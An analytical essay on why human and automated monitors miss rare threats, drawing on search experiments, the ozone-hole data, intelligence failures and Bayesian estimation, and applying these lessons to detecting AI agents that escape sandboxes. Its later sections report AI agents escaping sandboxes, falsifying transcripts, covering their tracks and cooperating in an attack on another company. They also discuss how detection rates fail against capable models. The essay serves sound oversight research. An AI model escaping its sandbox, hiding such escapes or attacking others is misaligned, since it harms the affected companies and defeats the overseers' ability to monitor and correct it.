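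Searchers appear to miss targets even more often as the targets become rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches by players of a game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, and players had less practice with them.

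Practice with known targets helps people find rare ones, within limits. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added pictures with known targets to a search for rare targets and told people afterwards where the known targets were. People then found more of the real targets. In earlier research, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones even when they were forced to wait before answering or shown which parts of the picture they had not looked at. Further experiments suggested that the extra pictures helped by making targets seem more common. But when people had to look for two different letters, they improved mainly at finding the letter that appeared more often in the extra pictures. By analogy, an SEC examiner who practises on disguised Ponzi schemes might improve mainly at finding Ponzi schemes.

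### A gorilla in the lung

All these people knew what they were looking for, but Trafton Drew and colleagues tested whether people notice something they are not looking for. In 2013 they asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into several slices of one scan. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that only four of the radiologists and none of the novices who did the same task noticed it. Eye-tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

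*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) explains why this differs from an ordinary oversight. A radiologist looking for lung cancer also knows to report pneumonia, but has no reason to watch for gorillas. Searching for small white nodules can even steer attention away from a large dark shape. The gorilla is thus a fairly close match for a hypothesis missing from a monitor's list.

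The experiment shows that a trained person with all the evidence on one screen can miss something obvious. It is weaker evidence of how much expectation contributed, because Drew and colleagues did not include a comparison group warned to expect odd objects. A gorilla also has no medical meaning, although *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes other studies that used medically important unexpected findings, such as a large breast mass.

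Most of the people in the table noticed the signs and then explained them away, so their errors were of judgment more than perception. The Israeli officers read and answered V.'s messages, and the SEC's enforcement staff read Markopolos's complaint. The experiments on overlooking things are better evidence about people who scan large volumes of routine material, such as the security staff in the hypothetical company. Anthropic's comparison is closer to the errors of judgment. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 mostly concluded that the outputs the original had called simulated were real.

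### The ozone readings that nobody deleted

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole is a popular example of expectations built into software. In the usual story, NASA's software discarded very low ozone readings because its programmers thought them impossible, and nobody at NASA knew about the hole until British scientists reported it in May 1985. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) writes that he had often told this story himself, but found it partly wrong when he looked for a source.

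The software marked readings below 180 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, as suspect but kept them. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data at NASA, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the calculation relied on 21 standard ozone profiles, from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range. The limits came from earlier measurements, and scientists expected global ozone to fall by only about 1% a decade.

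By their account, events went as follows:

1. NASA was months behind with its data, so it did not process the readings for October 1983 until June 1984.
2. The team noticed the flagged readings within hours. It first suspected the instrument, which was well past its design life, and soon ruled that out.
3. It then checked the satellite against the research station at the South Pole, whose published figures were normal and about twice as high. Those figures were wrong, probably because of an operator's error, but nobody knew that yet.
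4. In October 1984 new data from the station agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August.
5. The British paper appeared in May 1985, before the conference.

Joseph Farman, who led the British work, gave a less favorable account. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's article, he said the software had been flagging about 70% of the October data while nobody looked. Bhartia and McPeters have a reputation to defend, and we have only their word that they noticed within hours. But the December 1984 summary is good evidence that NASA knew before Farman published.

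Disbelief may have made the team slower to trust its readings, but the faulty figures from the South Pole would have made an open-minded team hesitate too. Communication also failed. Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings, but the letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments. A Japanese scientist presented low readings at a conference in 1984, and few people noticed.

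The flag was a sensible design. Much like a catch-all hypothesis, it set aside readings that the standard profiles could not explain and left the cause open. But such a flag is only useful if somebody counts how often it is raised. A sudden jump in the share of suspect readings is itself evidence of a problem, whether a broken instrument or a hole in the ozone layer.

### Hindsight

Bhartia and McPeters complain that the tidy version of the ozone story got into textbooks. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how knowing an outcome can distort judgment. He gave people accounts of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the event had ended. He then asked them to estimate how likely each possible ending had been, as if they did not know the outcome. People who had been told an ending rated it more likely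 than people who had not.

Every case in the table is open to this objection. The best reply is that some people drew the right conclusion from the available evidence before the outcome was known, and wrote it down, so readers don't have to guess what could have been noticed. V.'s messages date from July 2023, and Markopolos began writing to the SEC in 2000.

A weakness of the reply is that somebody is nearly always predicting disaster, and historians remember the people who were right. An Israeli commander could not have known how much attention V. deserved without knowing how often equally detailed warnings had come to nothing. A more reliable cure for Fischhoff's problem is to ask people who do not know the outcome to judge the original evidence, as Green and colleagues recommend for hospital deaths.

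### Choosing only failures

Most of these cases are famous because monitors failed, so they offer little evidence of how often fixed beliefs play a part when monitors succeed. Suppose fixed beliefs played a part in nine out of ten failures. That would be striking if they played a part in only two out of ten successes, but it would not help explain why monitors fail if the figure for successes was also nine out of ten. Dahl included foiled attacks in his research partly for this reason.

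The same problem that made de Berk look guilty weakens the calculation about Madoff. Five reviews in a row would all fail only once in 32 times, but a regulator that examines thousands of firms will have some runs of failures by chance, and the public hears about the worst.

Successful warnings are hard to collect. Agencies are more likely to keep them secret, and a warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm afterwards. It is also not always clear which cases count as successes. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, thought American intelligence had plainly foreseen the growing Soviet involvement in Afghanistan before the invasion of December 1979. Douglas MacEachin, another CIA veteran, called the same case a failure because the size of the invasion surprised policymakers. In *Heed the warning*, Ikani (2026) proposes rating warnings on a spectrum, since often only part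 of the warning process fails.

The more useful comparisons keep the evidence the same and vary the monitor. Several private firms saw the warning signs about Madoff and stayed away, while the SEC cleared him. The radiologists read the same mammograms twice. These comparisons show that the same evidence can lead to different results depending on who reads it and what they expect, but not how common disbelief is among failures.

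### Were the warnings there?

Kern, Gustafson and Hansen question the assumption, made in most accounts of failure, that there are always enough signs beforehand to give a warning. They analysed American diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1979 about Afghanistan before the Soviet invasion and Iran before the revolution. After removing faulty and duplicate records, they had about 14,000 cables on Afghanistan and 31,000 on Iran. They treated the quiet years up to the mid-1970s as a period of success.

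A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings got similar numbers. Kern and colleagues then looked for two things:

- *Signals in the noise* were cables whose content differed sharply from others in the same 90 days.
- *Connected dots* were abrupt changes, from one 30-day period to the next, in the average meaning of the cables or in how widely they varied.

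Unusual cables did not cluster before the crises and were slightly more common in the first half of the period. Some from 1974 and 1975 warned of instability in Afghanistan that did not bring down the government at the time. Abrupt changes became more frequent as the crises approached, but they were no larger than earlier ones. Kern and colleagues conclude that the analysts faced a steady flow of ambiguous reports, with no surge of clear warnings.

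They acknowledge that they ran no formal statistical tests, that the line between success and failure is approximate, and that the cables were only one of the analysts' sources. One of the strongest signals concerned the trade in dried apricots.

That cable also shows that the method measures unusual content. The ten odd log entries in the hypothetical company would probably not stand out on such a measure, because each resembled the harmless oddities around it. Only someone who considered the possibility of an intruder and weighed each entry against it would see them as a warning. The study is good evidence against the idea that warnings are obvious, but it cannot show whether an analyst with the right hypothesis could have found weak signs.

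The Iranian case hints that officials had not considered the Shah's fall as a possibility. In 1977 the CIA expected no radical change in Iranian politics in the near future. In November 1978, three months before the monarchy fell, the American ambassador sent a cable titled "Thinking the Unthinkable" that discussed the Shah's possible removal.

Kern and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one group of analysts marks possible signals before anyone knows the outcome and another group does not. This would avoid hindsight, but collecting enough real surprises might take years. Evans and colleagues shortened a similar wait by planting known cancer cases, and a security team could do the same with staged intrusions.

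## What prior to give AI behaviour nobody has seen

A security team can stage only the kinds of intrusion it has thought of. For behaviour that no AI model has yet shown, it has to choose a prior without any cases to count. Two engineers at the hypothetical company drew opposite conclusions from the same ten log entries because their priors, though both tiny, were different.

### Can it, would it, would anyone have seen it?

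A prior for unseen behaviour is easier to set when split into three questions: whether a model can do it, whether it would if it could, and whether anyone would have noticed. These match the three beliefs that led people to miss threats in earlier cases. Tests of ability help answer the first question, and records of what models did when they had the opportunity help answer the second. Answering the third requires planting test cases and counting how many are caught, because nobody can count the real ones that were missed.

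The answer to the third question determines how reassuring it is that no alarm has gone off. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model could break out of a sandbox, and a 10% chance that a model with that ability would do so during a month of testing. The chance of a breakout that month is then 5%. If the month passes without an alarm, and the alarms catch 90% of breakouts, the chance that one happened unnoticed is about 0.5%. If the alarms catch only 20%, that chance is about 4%.

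The three answers are also connected. A model skilled enough to escape is probably also better at hiding its escape, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts in July. A detection rate measured on clumsy planted escapes is therefore probably higher than the rate for a capable model.

Public evidence about the second question existed before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 with information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These included escapes from sandboxes and attempts to cover their tracks. Anyone who had read the report had little reason to think that agents would never break out. The scale was new in July, when hundreds of agents cooperated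 to attack another company.

### Rates for things that have never happened

The oldest method comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his rule puts the chance that it happens on the next trial at:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 10,000 test runs without a breakout, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1 in 10,002 that the next run will have one. The rule treats every possible rate, from never to always, as equally likely before the first run. This is a generous assumption for strange events, since with no runs the rule gives a probability of one half.

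On the same assumption, the chance of at least one breakout in the next *m* runs, after *n* clean runs, is m / (n + m + 1). A company that has had 10,000 clean runs and plans 10,000 more therefore has about a 50% chance of at least one breakout.

The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of an estimate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without an event is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound. After 10,000 runs without a breakout, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a company would have about 300 breakouts in its next million runs.

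In both rules, *n* includes only runs that somebody has properly examined. If staff read a random 1% of the 10,000 transcripts, *n* is 100 and the bound rises to 3%. If they read all of them but would notice only one breakout in five, the bound is 15/*n*, or 0.15%.

Neither rule can be used for behaviour that nobody has named, because a monitor cannot count how often something undefined has failed to happen. Alan Turing found a way round this while working on the German navy's Enigma, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate requires sorting the observations by kind and counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

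chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / number of observations

Suppose a team has records of 200 incidents. In 150, an agent cheated on a test, in 38 it exceeded its permissions, and the other 12 were each unlike anything else in the file. A collection with many one-off items is probably far from complete, so the share of one-offs gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, here 12/200, or 6%.

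The estimate doesn't measure how harmful the new kind will be, and it depends on how the team sorts incidents into kinds. A team that put the 12 odd incidents together under "other" would have no kinds seen once, so its estimate would be zero. Misfiling also lowers the estimate. The moderator of the German wiki treated the agents' posts as spam, which put a new kind of event into a large existing category. If the team had misfiled six of its 12 odd incidents this way, its estimate would be 3%. A monitor that explains every incident as something familiar will therefore also get a low estimate of how much is left to discover.

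### When the next model differs from the last

All three methods assume that the next run comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and a new model breaks that assumption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that, according to OpenAI, the sandbox weakness behind the July escape was not new. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. Up until the escape, someone applying Laplace's rule to those runs would have grown more confident with each one that the next would end the same way.

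The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. If ten earlier models each completed 100,000 runs without a breakout, and each run is a trial, Laplace's rule gives the next run a risk of about 1 in a million. If each model is a trial instead, the eleventh model has a 1 in 12 chance of breaking out at some point. The first calculation treats the new model as more of the same, while the second leaves out how long the old ones behaved well.

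A compromise is to estimate the chance that the new model differs from its predecessors in a way that matters. If that chance is 5%, and a model that differs would break out in one run in 100, the first run has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of a breakout. The million clean runs by older models do not reduce this risk, but 500 clean runs by the new model, under a monitor that would have caught a breakout, would lower the chance that it differs in this way from 5% to about 0.03%.

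But those 500 runs must give the model a real opportunity to show the behaviour, which most of the runs in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts did not.

### Leaving room for the unlisted explanation

The true explanation of an incident may also be missing from a monitor's list of hypotheses. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 including a catch-all hypothesis without assigning it a probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) agree with him in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. People usually choose a prior for a theory by comparing it with other theories, and "none of the above" has no content to compare.

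In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She starts with two hypotheses. After all five tests come back positive, she thinks of a third, that her test strips are contaminated.

| Hypothesis | Chance of five positive tests |
|---|---|
| The kitchen takes precautions, so 1% of dishes are infected | 1 in 10 billion |
| The kitchen takes no precautions, so 20% are infected | 1 in 3,125 |
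| The test strips are contaminated | Certain |

If a careful kitchen and a careless one start out equally likely, the results make the careless one about three million times as probable. If the inspector considered only those two hypotheses, she would be practically certain that the kitchen was careless. But even if she had initially thought contaminated strips 100 times less likely than a careless kitchen, she should now favour the strips by about 31 to 1.

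Before she thought of the strips, they were part of the catch-all. The catch-all has no definite likelihood, because it also includes possibilities such as the strips never reacting to anything, which would make five positive results impossible. To average over everything in it, she would need weights for possibilities she has not listed. So she cannot calculate a posterior for the catch-all, or an exact one for either kitchen hypothesis. She can calculate only how the listed hypotheses compare with each other, which does not show that any of them is true. Similarly, comparing its two suspects, a commercial model and an open-weight model used by a human attacker, more carefully would not have led Hugging Face to the right answer.

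Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that people will usually look for a new hypothesis when the evidence is very improbable on every listed hypothesis and more probable results were possible. Lindley's hundred zeros don't meet this condition as an exact sequence, because a fair coin makes every sequence of a hundred tosses equally improbable. The scientist would have to count the zeros instead, because a total of about fifty is much more probable than a hundred. A monitor likewise needs to choose totals to track, such as the number of alerts it cannot explain.

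When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, Wenmackers and Romeijn take its prior out of the catch-all's share and keep the ratios between the old hypotheses the same. Evidence the monitor already has can then support the new hypothesis. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning guarantees that predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis, but *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this method loses that guarantee. This can happen when there is an endless series of new hypotheses that each fit the past data perfectly and then fail. The proposed solution is to give a new hypothesis no extra credit for fitting old data, so that only new data can count in its favour.

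A monitoring team that forms a theory from one set of logs can test it on logs that nobody has read, which are as good as new data. Anthropic's unread transcripts were therefore a fair test of the idea that its models had been online.

Someone who has to plan a team's work may still want a number for the catch-all. One option is to check, for each past incident, whether the eventual explanation was on the team's first list. If it was missing in three incidents out of ten, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 33%, that it will be missing in the next one. The team would have to use its ordinary incidents, since failures often become famous because the explanation was missing.

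### How well experts have forecast AI

Experts can use knowledge that simple counting leaves out, but their record on AI is mixed. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with very good records in forecasting tournaments. Most of them did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025.

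That result also affected their estimates of danger. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level. AI had already reached it when the study came out.

Mathematics produced bigger surprises. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares recent forecasts with what happened. In one of those forecasts, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem in about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and in September OpenAI had published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had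 given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. They expected AI to help much more than it did, and the virologists made the least accurate predictions. The table adds results from a 2022 tournament, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and from a 2026 survey, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

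| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? (asked in 2022) | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
| When will AI solve a major open problem in mathematics? (December 2024) | About 2054 | By October 2026 |
| How long a software task will AI complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? (April–May 2026) | Experts 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
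| What share of novices with AI help will complete three core laboratory tasks? (2025) | 27% | 5.2% |
| What will a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost in 2024? (2022) | Superforecasters $4.50, experts $3.50 | $7.50 |

The forecasters underestimated AI on mathematics, software and written tests, but overestimated how much it would help people with hands-on tasks. So a monitor should not simply raise all its estimates. The misses on AI tests probably share one cause, unexpectedly fast progress, so they are closer to one mistake than several. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple program that assumed current trends would continue. Extending the measured trend is therefore a reasonable way to start estimating what a model can do.

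These forecasts help very little in predicting what a model would do, because no question in the table covered whether an agent would attack someone without instructions. A panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) answered a more relevant question between 19 May and 10 June, while OpenAI's agents were already posting on the German wiki. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The July attack was far too small to test that forecast.

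AI forecasters could make it practical to ask thousands of unusual questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a contest, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to find out how much of this skill carries over to less conventional questions. A person or program also has to think of each question before an AI forecaster can answer it.

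### A ranking published four days too early

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) considered how outsiders could use mainly public information to detect AI that is beyond human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source investigation, and compared two threats. In one, an agent escapes its developer and gathers money, computing power or other resources. In the other, an institution gives an AI system legitimate access to something important, such as military supplies, and the system gradually goes beyond what anyone intended.

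They recommended prioritizing the institutional threat in the near term because it needed no new capabilities, whereas current systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities an escaping agent would need. The paper, published on 23 June 2026, stated that no real incidents had been confirmed. Four days later, OpenAI's responders found agents using the message board. The attack on Hugging Face followed within weeks.

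The July attack did not show that the ranking was wrong. The escaping agent in Bollinger and colleagues' scenario accumulates resources and causes significant harm, whereas OpenAI's agents mainly tried to find out how a test was scored. Bollinger and colleagues also warned that the capability gap was closing fast and recommended building the means to detect escapes. But METR's report had already described sandbox escapes in May, so the first step of the scenario was no longer hypothetical.

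Bollinger and colleagues' list of possible signs included two that later appeared. One was activity faster than any human could sustain, which appeared when agents made roughly 13,000 edits to the German wiki in a week. They gave this sign a low value because it is easy to imitate. The other was unexpected connections to outside systems, which they considered very valuable but hard for outsiders to see without a regulator's powers. OpenAI and Anthropic could have looked for such connections themselves.

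### When to look and when to act

A threat can be worth a check that takes little effort even if it is the less likely of two. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, use the term "consequence neglect" for focusing on how probable each scenario is and too little on how much it would matter. They show how a common way of judging analysts encourages this. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a ruler will stay in power. If her managers count correct predictions, she will score 0.6 on average by predicting that he will stay. If she instead reports both probabilities, and gets 0.6 points if he stays and 0.4 if he goes, her average falls to 0.52. An analyst judged this way has no reason to mention a danger with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

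A monitor can instead calculate how small a probability has to be before it is safe to ignore. A check is worth making if:

probability > cost of the check / loss the check would avert

A check that costs $2,000 and would avert a loss of $50 million is worth running if the probability of the behaviour is above 1 in 25,000. Acting on a suspicion usually costs much more than checking it. If stopping a series of tests costs $5 million and would avert the same loss, the threshold for stopping is 1 in 10. At any probability between the two thresholds, the monitor should run the check but let the tests continue.

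The two engineers at the hypothetical company can agree that a $2,000 check is worth paying for even when they disagree about how likely an intruder is. The engineer who starts from 1 in 10,000 should pay for the check before seeing any odd log entries. The engineer who starts from 1 in 100 million should pay for it after eight entries, although that engineer would need seventeen to think an intruder was more likely than not.

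This makes the exact prior less important. Laplace's rule, counting each earlier model as one trial, gave the eleventh model a 1 in 12 chance of breaking out. Someone who finds the behaviour outlandish enough to divide this by 100 still gets 1 in 1,200, well above the threshold for looking.

The loss in the formula includes only the damage the check would prevent. If the check would find a real intruder half the time, the threshold doubles to 1 in 12,500. A check that would find the intruder only after the damage was done might not be worth making.

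### How false alarms limit the search

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance because attacks are rare. In an example from the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of network traffic is hostile and a detector classifies both hostile and harmless traffic correctly 90% of the time, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

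Breakouts by AI agents should be much rarer than that. The next table assumes ten breakouts in a million runs.

| Breakouts caught | False alarms | Real alarms | False alarms in total | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 runs | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 100% | 1 in 100 runs | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 runs | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 runs | 9 | 10 | 47% |

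Catching every breakout hardly improves the share of real alarms. Reducing false alarms a hundredfold improves it about ninetyfold.

Even in the first row, each alarm has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being real, so by the earlier formula a $2,000 check on each is worthwhile. But 10,000 checks would cost $20 million, and if each took a day, they would occupy about 45 people for a year. If breakouts were 100 times rarer, each alarm would have about a 1 in 111,000 chance of being real, and the checks would no longer be worth the money. Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore a detector or switch it off.

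*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, that responding to every signal is expensive but a detector is useless if people ignore its signals. It proposes policies that set a waiting time before a response. Another solution is to make the first check cheap. If it costs a dollar for a program to search a transcript for outside addresses, the probability threshold for using it is 1 in 50 million. People or slower programs can then examine what it finds, as in Anthropic's two-stage scan. The early checks should also not harm anyone under suspicion, since some of the links they find will be false.

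### Too many strange hypotheses

One objection is that anyone can invent bizarre threats, such as agents hiding messages in the cafeteria menu or in the timing of the office lights. A company that spent $2,000 checking every such idea would have no time for other work.

The probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 100%, which limits the cost of checking them. At most 25,000 of them can have a probability of 1 in 25,000 each, and checking all of those would cost $50 million, which is no more than the loss at stake. If someone thinks of a million rival hypotheses, their average probability can be no more than 1 in a million, far below the threshold.

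This argument is weaker when several hypotheses can be true together. For example, agents could use both the menu and the lights. But one check can often cover many hypotheses. A list of every outside address contacted during a supposedly sealed test could reveal an escaped agent, a thief or a badly configured network, without anyone having to imagine the method in advance.

Exaggerating the loss is an easier way to abuse the formula. If somebody claims that the loss would be $50 trillion instead of $50 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 25 billion, and almost any imagined danger justifies a search. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this opposite mistake "probability neglect". One safeguard is to require people to name the trace they expect to find before the search starts. If they say that the agents would leave no trace, a search would not prevent any loss, so there is no reason to pay for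 one.

### Which aids are worth using

Several methods may help monitors take unfamiliar threats seriously, though the evidence for them varies. In the CIA's trials of Bayes' rule around 1970, analysts weighed each new item separately from their overall opinion. Anthropic's experiment with Mythos 5 gives this idea some support, because fresh copies of the model recognised far more real outputs than the original had.

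It is much harder to test whether the resulting probabilities are accurate. If analysts give each of 20 possible wars a 5% chance, and are exactly right, there is still a 36% chance that none of the wars happens and a 26% chance that two or more do. Twenty cases would therefore do little to distinguish these analysts from others who said 3% or 8%. The method also cannot give any weight to a hypothesis nobody has listed.

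Richards Heuer recommended a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which at least requires analysts to list the hypotheses. They draw a grid of hypotheses and evidence, mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This works well with strong evidence, such as share records that contradict Madoff's statements, but less well with many weak signs. Each of the company's ten log entries is consistent with an accident, a fault and an intruder, so a simple grid shows a tie and leaves out that each entry was three times as probable with an intruder.

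Analysts may also list an alternative without weighing it. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite a textbook that tells analysts to rank their hypotheses by credibility and select from the top, which can discard those that are unlikely but serious. They also note that the opening section of the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons gave 42 paragraphs to the view that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes and two, in a text box, to doubts about the nuclear evidence.

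Searching old records after a new disclosure has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting its search, and independent researchers found OpenAI's agents in wiki pages that had been public for months. METR searched its own evaluations and had found no such attack by August. Three searches are too few to estimate a success rate, and organisations that find nothing have less reason to announce it. But the searches took little effort relative to the damage similar incidents could do. A company that stores only its analysts' explanations, though, will have little to search.

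Outside reviewers are a promising addition, though the case for them still rests mostly on a proposal. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months.

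Outsiders sometimes share insiders' beliefs. In 1973 American intelligence repeated Israel's assessment back to it. But outsiders can help just by asking for files. While collecting files for METR, Anthropic's staff discovered that their first search had missed a set of transcripts.
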